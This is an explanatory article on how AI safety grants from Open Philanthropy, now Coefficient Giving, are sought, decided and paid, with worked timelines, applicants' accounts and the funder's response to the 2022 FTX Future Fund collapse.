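# What it is like to apply for and hold an AI grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving)

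## What is Open Philanthropy, and how do AI projects come to apply to it?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a US grantmaking organisation and the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. It supports roughly a dozen causes, including AI, malaria, lead poisoning, farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. Its AI grants go to research groups, university labs, think tanks, training programmes and individuals changing careers. Some recipients and rejected applicants have written publicly about how long they waited, what reasons they were given and whether their funding continued.

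Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017) in *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving*. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion and now wanted to advise many more donors. It turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can pay into. Donors besides Good Ventures gave over $100 million on its advice in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time of the announcement.

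### Who pays

A successful applicant is usually paid by an organisation other than Coefficient Giving LLC, where most of the funder's staff work. The LLC recommends the grant to an affiliated or outside body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust, which runs the legal checks and sends the money. This makes little practical difference to most grantees. *Grantmaking Process*, Coefficient Giving's public description of how it works, reports that over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants ended in payment, and that in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. The choice of payer can still matter for tax. Coefficient Giving's answers to grantees' questions explain that money from its donor-advised funds at the Silicon Valley and National Philanthropic bodies counts towards the public support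 test for US charities, while money from Good Ventures does not.

The distinction between recommending a grant and funding it matters more when Good Ventures does not want to pay. Soon after the November 2024 US election, Luke Muehlhauser, of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors. One commenter proposed that people stop saying "OP is funding X", because a recommendation no longer meant near-certain money from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser agreed, but said the commenter was wrong to estimate that Good Ventures provided 95% or more of all the giving Open Philanthropy influenced, in particular for the AI governance team.

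The funder's later total gives Muehlhauser some support. The commenter estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, so the $100 million from other donors was about a seventh of the total. The commenter wanted to leave out grants that donors would have made anyway, which would shrink that share. But when Open Philanthropy changed its name, the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* reported that outside donors' money had gone mostly to global health, so we can't assume that they also supplied a seventh of the AI money.

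### Scale, and why one funder's manners matter

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 total. These figures are from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 statement by the head of that grantmaking. Commitments in August 2026 came to $352 million, about as much as in the whole of 2025. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Applicants' accounts from 2022 or 2024 therefore describe a much smaller operation.

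According to the funder's statement, it is limited mainly by staff time, not money, and will keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. Careful replies take staff time, which may help explain why an applicant might report a long silence or a one-line refusal.

Benjamin Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, estimated that over half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy, and that organisations it supported often got 80% of their funding from it. This was one person's estimate, made after helping to allocate a round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a smaller funder of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, written in October 2025 under the old name, similarly described the funder and Good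 Ventures as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. It added that many of the funder's top grantees want no more than a minority of their money from any single source, and that the funder had occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts one for one to help them achieve this.

A slow or unexplained answer is a nuisance to a charity with five likely funders, but a more serious problem for an organisation that gets 80% of its budget from one. When it can hire depends on when the funder replies, and it may have only a casual remark about next year's grant to plan on. If the funder says no without giving reasons, there may be no other funder of comparable size to ask.

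A commenter under Muehlhauser's post argued that when one funder is so central, not only grantees but also people deciding whether to move into a field need to know which parts of it that funder will not support. Muehlhauser doubted that this should change anyone's plans much, at least in right-of-centre AI policy, which he said was short of promising projects rather than money. Even if that is true, it may not help a founder whose project Open Philanthropy judged unpromising.

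Dependence on Coefficient Giving seems to be easing, though unevenly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum from summer 2026, credits Coefficient Giving with about $400 million in 226 public AI safety grants in 2025, or roughly $1.8 million a grant. (This counts public grants from two of its funds, so it does not match the $351 million above.) The next largest funder, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, moved $60 million. For 2026 the digest expects $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. Many of these numbers are best guesses. If they are roughly right, the other funders' combined total will approach Coefficient Giving's for the first time in the digest's table. Funding for small grants is less settled. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF),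 which gave small grants to individuals and new projects, announced in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that they were shutting it, and a new Transformative AI Fund with a similar remit has opened in its place.

### An approach from staff, or an open call

Most grantees never fill in a public form. Coefficient Giving says its staff usually identify them directly, when a grant investigator (the staff member who examines a proposal and argues for or against it internally) notices a person or organisation and arranges a conversation. On a page from about 2023, Open Philanthropy said it expected to fund "very few" unsolicited proposals, had no formal process for them and might not reply. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism, and other topics* mentions a general application, now available for some projects that fit none of the open calls.

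Besides finding existing groups, Coefficient Giving considers it part of its job to help create organisations it thinks should exist, according to its September 2026 statement. It gave an initial $10 million to help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its grantmakers also urged existing grantees to ask for more money, and the statement cites Redwood Research (more than $70 million over two years) and Epoch AI ($68 million over three) as examples. Junior staff may help develop new organisations too. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for fellows from MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, lists scoping new projects, including new organisations, among the duties.

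Everybody else comes in through a request for proposals, a published call for applications on a stated subject. These are the main ones for AI work since 2025:

- Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, for technical research, closed on 15 April 2025. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million through it over five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and listed 21 research areas with its favourites starred. Academics could ask for money to start a lab, existing research organisations for general support, and founders for the cost of a new institute, though new institutes faced a higher bar (the level of expected benefit per dollar that a grant must reach). A related call covered better tests of what AI systems can do.
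- The AI governance call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, closed on 25 January 2026. Anyone could apply, from any country, for work on law, policy, company practice or international agreements. First grants typically ran at $200,000 to $2 million a year, and applicants who needed less were asked to try other funders before this one. Either Good Ventures or one of more than twenty other philanthropists might pay.
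- The capacity-building call remains open. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invited organisations and individuals, full-time or part-time, to propose work such as training and mentoring programmes, events and media. A listing under the funder's new name, *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, still describes it as a rolling call.
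- Career development and transition funding is for individuals at any stage who want to study, take an unpaid internship or spend some time moving into the field.
- Project Tailwind, which opened in September 2026, seeks founders of new AI safety organisations. Grants start at $200,000 for exploring an idea and rise past $200 million for scaling one up, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Individuals with no legal entity may apply for the smallest tier. For-profit founders may apply too if they form a public-benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter.

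The calls for research and governance began with an expression of interest, a short form used to decide which applicants to invite to send a full proposal. For technical research, the form ran to 300 words. For governance, Coefficient Giving suggested spending no more than an hour on it and estimated that the full proposal would take two to six hours. Trying with a weak case therefore takes little time. In 2025, Open Philanthropy asked researchers to apply even if they were unsure they would accept a grant, partly to find out how much demand there was.

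Since then, Coefficient Giving has moved towards having its staff seek out projects. When it closed the governance call, it said its staff would spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves, and that it had not decided when to run another call. Its *About Project Tailwind* describes paid referrals, talent scouts and direct outreach alongside the public form. Tailwind also reverses some earlier advice, because the governance call discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims, and eight months later the funder was advertising for people to start them. An established group with a friendly investigator can ignore most of this, because existing grantees are told to write to their investigator and skip the form, but a newcomer with no contacts has to watch which calls are open. Todd thought Open Philanthropy could easily miss small new organisations and individuals because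 it was large and short of staff.

Few applicants are ineligible because of their legal status. The funder can support US and foreign charities, universities, individuals, and companies with a charitable purpose, and it can fund some lobbying. An organisation must be legally established before it can receive money. It does not need tax-exempt status, but the legal checks are heavier without it. The funder firmly caps overheads at 10% of direct costs for universities and usually allows other organisations up to 15%.

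### The stages of a grant

Coefficient Giving divides the process into five stages, though its funds vary them and some regularly skip the opening one.

That opening stage is called "Strong Interest". The investigator talks to the possible grantee and writes a short note so that senior colleagues can object before anyone does much work. Renewals of similar size and proposals from an open call often skip this stage.

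The investigator asks what the work is, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and what the grantee would do with more or less money. The investigator then decides whether to argue for the grant.

Conditional approval is the internal decision to recommend the money. The investigator submits a fuller written case, and the approvers discuss it, usually without needing anything more from the applicant. According to the September 2026 statement, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Some senior staff can also recommend grants from a small discretionary pool without following the standard procedure.

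The grants team then collects the legal and practical details for formal approval, and the organization that pays the grant makes its own checks. The funder cannot legally promise the money until those checks are finished.

In the last stage, evaluation and close, the investigator checks in occasionally by call or form. Most grantees don't have to write a formal report. Near the end of the grant, grantees eligible for renewal go through another investigation.

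This description comes from the funder. Applicants' public accounts of the process come from people who chose to speak, not from a sample of everyone who applied.

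## How long does a decision take?

Judging by the funder's published figures, a decision takes roughly five weeks to three and a half months once a grant investigator takes up a proposal. The money usually arrives three to eleven weeks after the decision, sooner for US nonprofits and later for foreign universities. Applicants have published very few dates, so outsiders can only partly check these figures.

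### The published figures

Open Philanthropy used to estimate that a typical investigation took one to three months and required 2 to 10 hours of work from the applicant, much of it calls and emails. A small or urgent grant, or one to an organisation its staff knew well, could take a week or less. Larger or more complicated projects could take six to nine months or longer. After the investigation, senior staff usually needed one or two weeks to give conditional approval.

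Coefficient Giving has since revised several of these numbers. The payment figures in the table are medians for one calendar year, and everything else is what the funder describes as typical.

| | Open Philanthropy, earlier | Coefficient Giving, current |
|---|---|---|
| Typical investigation | 1–3 months | 1–3 months |
| Simplest cases | a week or less | no figure |
| Complex cases | 6–9 months or more | 4–6 months |
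| Applicant's time | 2–10 hours | about 20 hours |
| Conditional approval | 1–2 weeks | 1–2 weeks |
| Formal approval to payment, US nonprofit | 25 days (2023) | 22 days (2024) |
| The same, university | 52 days (2023) | 50 days in the US, 76 abroad (2024) |
| The same, international recipient | 47 days (2023) | 40 days, universities excluded (2024) |
| The same, individual | 23 days (2023) | 22 days (2024) |

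The biggest change is in the estimate of the applicant's own time. Twenty hours is twice the top of the old range, and Coefficient Giving doesn't explain the increase. Its grants have grown a great deal, which may be part of the reason, or the old estimate may have been too low. Some applicants also go through the newer Strong Interest stage before an investigation starts, and Coefficient Giving gives no time estimate for that stage.

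Payment got three days faster for US nonprofits. The comparison is less reliable for universities because the 2024 table, unlike the 2023 one, separates American universities from foreign ones.

In the current description, the payment medians run from "Stage 3" to payment. Stage 3 is now conditional approval, but under the old numbering it was formal approval. The column heading is still "formal approval", so the sums below treat the medians as starting there.

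### Adding up the stages

Anyone planning a budget needs the total, which the funder does not publish. Taking a month as 30 days, the older figures give this for a US nonprofit:

- At the quick end, 30 days of investigation, 7 of conditional approval and 25 to payment make 62 days.
- At the slow end, 90 days of investigation, 14 of conditional approval and 25 to payment make 129 days.

Universities waited a median of 52 days for payment, so the same calculation gives them a total of 89 to 156 days. The 2024 medians give similar totals of 59 to 126 days for a US nonprofit and 87 to 154 days for a US university. For a foreign university the total is 113 to 180 days, so a professor outside the US could wait about six months even if every stage goes normally.

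These totals describe an ordinary case, and a grant can take more or less time. The funder calls its ranges for investigation and conditional approval typical but doesn't say what share of grants fall within them. The payment figure is a median, so half of the grants in that group took longer. On the older figures, a small grant to a familiar US charity could be paid in under six weeks. A very complicated grant could take nine months to investigate, two weeks to approve and six months to process, or more than fifteen months in total, though nothing suggests that many grants are that slow at every stage.

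The turnaround time, from the start of the investigation to the decision, is only part of that total, at 37 to 104 days whoever the applicant is. Until conditional approval the applicant may get nothing, but almost every grant that reaches that stage is paid, so an organisation with some money in the bank can begin recruiting while the lawyers work. An organisation without money to keep operating has to wait for the transfer.

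The payment stage involves little work for the grantee. Open Philanthropy estimated that a grantee would spend about an hour answering its email about practical details, and that a standard US charity would spend another one or two hours on the paying organisation's checks. Universities and foreign recipients needed a few weeks just to settle the details.

### What the AI calls promised

People who apply through a request for proposals wait before any investigation starts. For AI governance, Coefficient Giving aimed to answer every expression of interest within three weeks, and most within one. Applicants who passed this stage then wrote a full proposal, and Coefficient Giving aimed to tell them within another three weeks whether it would open an investigation. It warned that a surge of expressions of interest or a busy outside adviser could delay the first answer.

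Screening could therefore take up to six weeks before the stages counted above began. At the slow end, a US nonprofit would receive its money after 168 days, or 126 if staff had approached it directly. Neither figure includes the time spent writing the proposal. Most rejected applicants heard within a week. Coefficient Giving stopped commenting on most expressions of interest, partly to keep those replies prompt.

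Fast rejections and slow acceptances seem deliberate, and not only in this call. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 guide from a career-advice charity, describes one grantmaker who looked for the information that might lead to a rejection soonest. This left more time for the strongest proposals and avoided stringing people along.

The 2025 technical call had a shorter first stage, with a reply to the expression of interest in two weeks. Open Philanthropy at first hoped to make a final decision "within roughly two months of your application", but the later version, which Coefficient Giving still hosts, counts the two months from when staff receive the full proposal. If "application" had meant the expression of interest, the new wording added the two weeks for a first reply plus the time the applicant spent on the proposal. If it had meant the full proposal, the change only clarified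 the timeline, though early readers could reasonably have expected an answer sooner than staff planned to give one.

After the call closed in April, the form stayed open until 15 July for people whom Open Philanthropy had encouraged to revise and resubmit, and for late applicants, who faced a higher bar. Staff had mostly moved on to other parts of the project, and Open Philanthropy warned on the page that replies would be slower than normal.

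Open Philanthropy expected to make most decisions on capacity-building applications within three months if applicants answered follow-up questions promptly, and as Coefficient Giving it still does. It set no separate time for a first reply. Applicants can ask for a faster decision, but staff may not be able to provide one.

These times are not unusual for AI safety philanthropy. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight, "perhaps much sooner". The $10 million call is for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Astralis is much smaller than Coefficient Giving, and most grants in this call will be between $100,000 and $2 million.

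It is hard to tell whether Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving kept their promises. Applicants to the 2025 and 2026 calls seem to have published few or no dated accounts, and Apart Research's complaint about late answers concerned renewal. The funder gives the median time to payment but not the median time to a decision.

### How applicants read "3 months or less"

The fullest public discussion of these promises concerns a project that never went through the application form. By December 2024, Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform where people raise money for charitable projects, had written a post listing several he thought deserved funding. One was an overview of the year's AI safety work by Arb, Gavin Leech's small research firm. Open Philanthropy staff learned of the overview from the post, and one of them, Matt Putz, replied that they planned to recommend $5,000 for it, on top of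 the roughly $10,000 it had already raised. He added that Leech could have applied through the capacity-building call, and worried that people didn't realise how broad that call was.

Chen had known vaguely about the call but hadn't thought it was meant for Leech, partly because the examples seemed aimed at the general public and Leech was writing for people already in the field. Chen also had the impression that Open Philanthropy mostly funded projects asking for $100,000 or more. Filling in the form looked like it would take between three hours and two days, which is a lot of effort for $5,000. And Chen thought the turnaround time was three months, too slow for a short project.

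Putz disputed most of this, saying that the capacity-building team made many grants under $100,000, far more than Open Philanthropy's other teams. Putz said the form would have taken Leech well under two days, but conceded that it was slightly long for a project this small. Putz added that the decision would probably have taken much less than three months, particularly if Leech had said it was urgent. Putz also quoted the form, where Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected to make most decisions in "3 months or less". It told applicants asking for over $500,000 to expect the full three months, or more in especially complex cases. Staff would let applicants know as soon as they could if a decision would take longer.

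Chen admitted to having read "3 months or less" as "about 3 months", a habit learned from seeing how organisations treat their published deadlines. Chen and Putz agreed that three months was reasonable for a request above $500,000, though Putz wrote, "I do personally wish we generally had faster response times."

The exchange is weak evidence of how long Open Philanthropy took to decide, because Leech didn't apply, Putz was guessing about a decision that nobody had to make, and Chen was giving an outsider's impression. It is much better evidence about who gets put off applying. Chen worked in AI safety funding and still misjudged both the likely grant size and the likely wait. People further from the field probably misjudge them more often. Stating a maximum without saying what usually happens encourages readers to plan around the maximum. Chen suggested listing past grants with their sizes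 and saying how long the form takes to fill in.

Chen's own experience as an applicant was with another funder, the SFF, which took about five months that year to decide on a request for up to $1.2 million and granted $90,000. Chen thought this was unusually slow because the SFF was changing its procedures, and estimated that decisions in earlier years took two to three months. Manifund tries to move money quickly because it believes a grantee who hears a month sooner can often start hiring a month sooner.

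### Is a long wait worse than an uncertain one?

JJ Hepburn, who ran the field-building group AI Safety Support until closing it, thinks applicants should care more about predictability than speed. Hepburn considers a decision that arrives on day 35 when expected on day 30 worse than one that arrives on day 85 when expected on day 90, because the applicant could plan around the second.

Hepburn argues that publishing average response times makes things worse. Suppose the median is N days and an applicant has waited N plus five. The application isn't exactly late, and the answer may come tomorrow or in another N days. The applicant can't tell whether it would be rude to send a reminder to the person who decides whether they keep their job. Hepburn compares this to a taxi app that shows the global average wait but not where the driver is.

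The argument rests on Hepburn's own bad experience of losing sleep over when to send follow-up emails and running out of money before the decision came. By then Hepburn had given up on the project without quite realising it, and would not have continued past the end of the grant even if the answer had been yes. Other people told Hepburn that they had won funding more than once and still chosen not to reapply. These accounts concern AI safety funding, mostly from the LTFF, and are not complaints about how long Open Philanthropy took, but they do show how a wait can end a project that the funder was going to support.

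One commenter on the thread disagreed that averages were useless, and complained that funders publish too little about the full spread of decision times for applicants to make an informed choice. The two positions are compatible because applicants' needs change. Someone deciding whether to apply, as Leech might have been, needs to know how long decisions usually take and how often they take much longer, but after applying they need a date.

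Hepburn proposed fixed application rounds with a firm decision date, set late enough that the funder would be embarrassed to miss it. Applicants could also protect themselves by setting their own deadline and withdrawing if it passed. A commenter replied that a fair number of the most valuable grants need an answer very quickly, and that some applications take far longer to assess than others. In a fixed round, easy cases wait unnecessarily and funders have to reject hard ones they haven't had time to understand. Hepburn accepted this trade-off and thought separate funds should serve different kinds of applicant.

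Lightspeed Grants, a funding round from the organisation Lightcone, announced a date for its main decisions and told every applicant within two weeks whether they would get a quick early grant. Hepburn thought the main decisions came later than expected but that the organisers handled the delay well. One of the organisers remembered being a week or two late at most. The round gave away about $10 million and took around eight months of staff time, plus the work of five paid evaluators. That is less money per month of staff time than Coefficient Giving expects from a new AI grantmaker, who should move over $30 million in a first year, though Lightspeed's grants were presumably much smaller.

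Giving each applicant a decision date once somebody has looked at the proposal would be simpler than fixed rounds and would avoid the objection to them. Open Philanthropy's promise to warn capacity-building applicants of delays beyond three months helped somewhat, but an applicant at day 60 still didn't know whether to expect an answer that week or a month later.

### Why it takes this long

The funder's usual explanation is a shortage of grantmakers. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that for a year or two this work had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity", partly because the organisation struggled to hire technical grantmakers. He was replying to a critic who guessed that only one person might be working on it full-time.

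The shortage of grantmakers persisted as the budget grew. Luke Muehlhauser, quoted by 80,000 Hours in 2026, said that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant millions of dollars would sit in an account for another year. A single call can bring in 500 projects, according to the same guide. Reading each for two hours would take one person about six months, before any investigation began.

This explanation deserves a little caution, because Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, the guide's writer used to work there, and the guide exists to persuade people to become grantmakers. Favaloro also said that when the team tried to find out what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to fund. More staff would presumably help with that too, since grantmakers now spend much of their time finding and shaping projects, but the shortage of projects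 means that a queue doesn't explain all the unspent money.

Staff numbers explain only part of the delay. Investigators also spend time on internal write-ups, and approvers may discuss a proposal and send it back to the applicant for changes. In its September 2026 statement, Coefficient Giving said that it had removed steps "that were adding delay", so its own procedure caused some of the earlier waiting.

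The funder also loses good projects when it decides slowly. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and wanted seed funding for a new organisation. Both had other offers. Brewer thought the grant probably wouldn't have happened if the grantmaking team had moved more slowly or had fewer people. Cases where the funder was too slow are harder to find, because founders who took another job instead have little reason to write about it.

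### Did 2026 make the process faster?

Coefficient Giving began 2026 with a larger budget and a strong belief that advanced AI might be only a few years away. That spring, George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate led a project to speed up its AI and biosecurity grantmaking. According to Coefficient Giving, investigations are now shorter, and requiring only one approval besides the investigator's leaves more decisions to the staff who know the proposal best. The steps it removed mattered most for grants that were clearly above the bar for funding.

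The change in approvals can't have saved much time by itself. Conditional approval took one to two weeks of a total 59 to 126 days for a US nonprofit, so abolishing it would shorten the wait by about a ninth. Investigation takes half to seven tenths of the total, so any large saving has to come from there. A lighter approval stage might help indirectly, if investigators can gather less information and spend less time writing for several senior readers. Payment takes a median of 22 days for a US nonprofit, and the statement doesn't mention anything that would shorten it.

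As an example of its new speed, Coefficient Giving cites the initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which it approved 12 days after the first conversation. On the published ranges, an ordinary grant would take at least 37 days to reach the same point. Open Philanthropy sometimes finished an investigation in a week or less, but it described those grants as small, urgent or for organisations it already knew. The $10 million grant was not small and the institute didn't exist yet, though the grant may have been urgent.

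Tsimerman's 12-day approval is very unlikely to be typical. Coefficient Giving chose the case as an example of how it treats grants clearly above the bar, in a statement that also launched Project Tailwind and invited founders to apply. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, so an investigator had much less to find out about Tsimerman's ability than about most founders'. The 12 days also don't include the time from approval to payment. Adding the median payment time for a US nonprofit would bring the total to 34 days, if the institute already had a legal form that could receive the money.

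The rise in spending doesn't necessarily mean faster decisions. Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million in 2026, and one large grant can take less staff time than many small ones. Total commitments could therefore triple without shortening the wait for an applicant asking for $100,000.

Coefficient Giving hasn't published the median time from application to decision before and after the spring of 2026, which would be better evidence of a general change. Its process page still gives one to three months for an investigation. A newcomer applying in late 2026 would do well to allow for that, plus the weeks needed for screening beforehand and payment afterward, and to ask the investigator for a date.

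## How fast does the funder move in an emergency?

The clearest public evidence comes from November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, a large new funder of AI safety work, collapsed. Within days, Open Philanthropy opened an emergency call for applications from the fund's grantees. It aimed to answer by each applicant's own deadline, or within six weeks if the case wasn't urgent. It also paused most of its own new grants in AI and related areas, so other applicants had to wait longer than usual.

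### What the grantees lost

The Future Fund, part of the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched in February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, by its own count. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund's staff announced the same day that they had resigned and were unlikely to honour their commitments (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

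It is hard to say how much of the money was for AI safety. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter article from the following month, repeats a *New York Times* figure of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. That total includes investments in companies, so safety researchers lost much less.

Some grantees had never received their money. Korbinian Kettnaker started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, expecting a $158,000 grant from the Future Fund. He couldn't find other funding by his college's deadline of 31 January, so he put his place on hold and left on 1 February. Howcroft doesn't mention whether he applied to Open Philanthropy or whether his research would have fitted its programmes.

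Other grantees had their money but were afraid to spend it. Under US bankruptcy law, a bankrupt company can sometimes recover payments it made in the 90 days before it filed. In February 2023, FTX asked recipients of its payments to return the money by the end of the month and said it might sue those who refused. The request didn't mention the Future Fund by name. One American grantee told Howcroft about trying to return more than $150,000. A lawyer who had heard from about a dozen recipients of $100,000 to $2 million said none had received a formal demand and many planned to wait.

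### Pausing ordinary grants

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced the pause on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. It covered what Open Philanthropy called longtermist work, which aimed to improve the very long-run future. In practice, this was work on AI risk, biosecurity and building up the effective altruism community.

Karnofsky reasoned that if the Future Fund stopped paying, many more projects would compete for Open Philanthropy's money, so it would have to raise the bar. Open Philanthropy's own resources had also shrunk, partly because shares in Meta had fallen. Berger (2023) wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that its available assets fell by almost half over 2022. Karnofsky didn't yet know how far the bar would rise and didn't want to keep making commitments until he did, which he hoped would be within a month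 or so.

Open Philanthropy made several exceptions. It would honour existing commitments and pay whatever its "core grantees" needed to avoid costly disruption. Staff could still recommend new grants that were urgent and very likely to meet the higher bar, especially small ones. The open calls still accepted applications, but staff mostly stopped evaluating them. Karnofsky expected to ask many applicants to wait a month or so and then to fund them within three months.

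The pause lasted about seven weeks, and staff could evaluate proposals again from about the end of December. An application that arrived on 10 November and would ordinarily have taken 37 days, the quick end of the older range, might have taken about 86. Karnofsky didn't publicly announce that the pause had ended until 30 January, so for 81 days applicants who relied on public statements had to assume it was still on.

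The exceptions to the pause favoured established grantees, who could expect help if a delay threatened their work, while newcomers had to show that their requests were urgent and clearly strong. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists a two-year, $1.25 million grant to the Alignment Research Center, dated November 2022. Open Philanthropy had already supported the center that March. The November grant may have been an exception, but staff could also have approved it before the pause began.

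Readers disagreed about whether Open Philanthropy should be raising its bar. One commenter thought it should spend considerably more over the following year. Another replied that a grant from FTX didn't prove that a project deserved one from Open Philanthropy. This commenter thought some projects should probably close, and preferred three-month exit grants to help people move on. A third pointed out that the researchers and their ideas were the same as before and only the money had gone, so each remaining dollar should achieve more than usual. That is a good argument for spending faster, although this commenter accepted that the bar had to rise somewhat after such a large, unexpected loss.

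The third commenter also suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about, because the staff had already done much of the vetting. Open Philanthropy did take advice from them.

### The emergency call

The emergency call was open to Future Fund grantees working in the same three areas. They could apply if they had not received some or all of the money promised to them, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside to return to FTX's creditors or customers. People whose funding the collapse had disrupted in other ways could also apply, such as those expecting a share of a grantee's Future Fund grant.

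Staff hadn't decided how to treat requests from people who wanted to return money, and they didn't know whether returning it would be legal. They encouraged these people to apply but told them not to assume they would get funding.

The call did not guarantee anyone a replacement grant. Open Philanthropy intended to judge applications by the same standard as in its other longtermist programmes, and warned that it might reject "a sizeable fraction" of them. Its one concession to the emergency was to consider the benefits of stability and continuity, so a project already under way could have a slightly better chance than an identical one that hadn't started. Open Philanthropy didn't say how much better.

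Staff prioritized urgent applications that seemed very likely to clear the new bar. For applications nearer the bar, they would try to answer by the applicant's deadline, or within six weeks if there wasn't one, but they might take longer because they were still deciding where to set the bar. The new guidance was ready around the end of December, about six weeks after mid-November.

Six weeks (42 days) is close to the quick end of Open Philanthropy's ordinary range, so for applicants without a deadline, the emergency process was about as fast as a quick ordinary grant and mainly saved paperwork. Applicants with a near deadline could hope for a faster decision. Open Philanthropy didn't promise to speed up payment, which took individuals a median of 23 days in 2023. A person who applied on 15 November, heard six weeks later and then waited the median time would have had the money around 19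 January, less than two weeks before the deadline Kettnaker's college gave him.

The form was very short, with one box for fewer than 20 words and another for fewer than 150. Both boxes had disappeared by the time one applicant commented. The applicant reported that Open Philanthropy had told people to write nothing new and attach only what they had already sent to the Future Fund. The applicant thought staff would ask for more detail later.

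This method worked because the applicants already had proposals that another funder had recently accepted. It would probably be slower in a different kind of emergency. A scientist who loses a government grant, for instance, may have only a proposal written for reviewers with quite different aims.

In the call, Open Philanthropy also asked to hear from people who might give more than $250,000. They could contribute to the effort or ask to see particular kinds of application, which staff would forward if the applicants agreed.

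### What applicants asked

Most of the public questions were practical, and staff answered many of them. One person asked whether grantees with plenty of runway should apply or leave the call for applications to those in urgent need, and a staff member said anyone eligible should feel free to apply. Another was worried about organisations that didn't want to pay salaries with money that they might have to return or that might prove morally tainted. Staff said they had meant to include these organisations but the wording might not have been clear.

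The form caused some confusion despite its length. One applicant couldn't tell whether "total grant amount" meant the sum requested or the sum promised, or whether "amount that has been committed but not received yet" meant the Future Fund's unpaid promises or the grantee's own spending commitments, such as salaries. Staff explained that both fields were about what the Future Fund had promised. Another applicant got an email receipt with many of the answers missing because of a technical error, which affected only the receipt. Staff fixed it.

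Somebody else asked whether there was a hard or soft deadline, because they needed to decide how much time to put into updating their old proposal. A fellow applicant explained how short the form was but didn't mention a deadline. The reply probably saved the person a good deal of work, though it was luck that another applicant had noticed the instructions and answered.

The most contested question was whether Open Philanthropy would insure grantees against repayment claims. The person who suggested this thought it might not cost much, since most claims would never come, and would spare a lot of people stress and excessive caution. Staff replied that they didn't expect to offer anything like that, "for various reasons". They later said they were still working out details and that worried grantees should apply anyway.

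Another commenter warned that a guarantee might backfire. A creditor has little reason to sue a graduate student with no savings, but more reason if a wealthy foundation has promised to pay, so the guarantee could attract lawsuits and make them harder to settle. The commenter still saw a case for some kind of insurance, which would cost less than replacing the whole grant because grantees might never have to repay the money. But insurance would be hard to design for grantees who felt a moral duty to return money that the law let them keep, since somebody would have to decide how much they owed.

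The bankruptcy estate's two-year period for bringing US claims ended in November 2024 without an extension, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary of a forum post. After that, recipients were probably safe from US claims if the estate hadn't sued them and they hadn't agreed to extend the deadline. Those in other countries might still face claims under local law. This suggests that a guarantee might have cost little, but the evidence is weak because no one knows how many claims a guarantee would have encouraged.

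### How far the bar rose

Karnofsky explained the new bar in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky merged their lists into one. The ranking also included some grants by FTX-associated funders. The staff involved compared pairs of grants and asked which they would make if they could make only one, because they didn't think numerical estimates of benefit were reliable enough.

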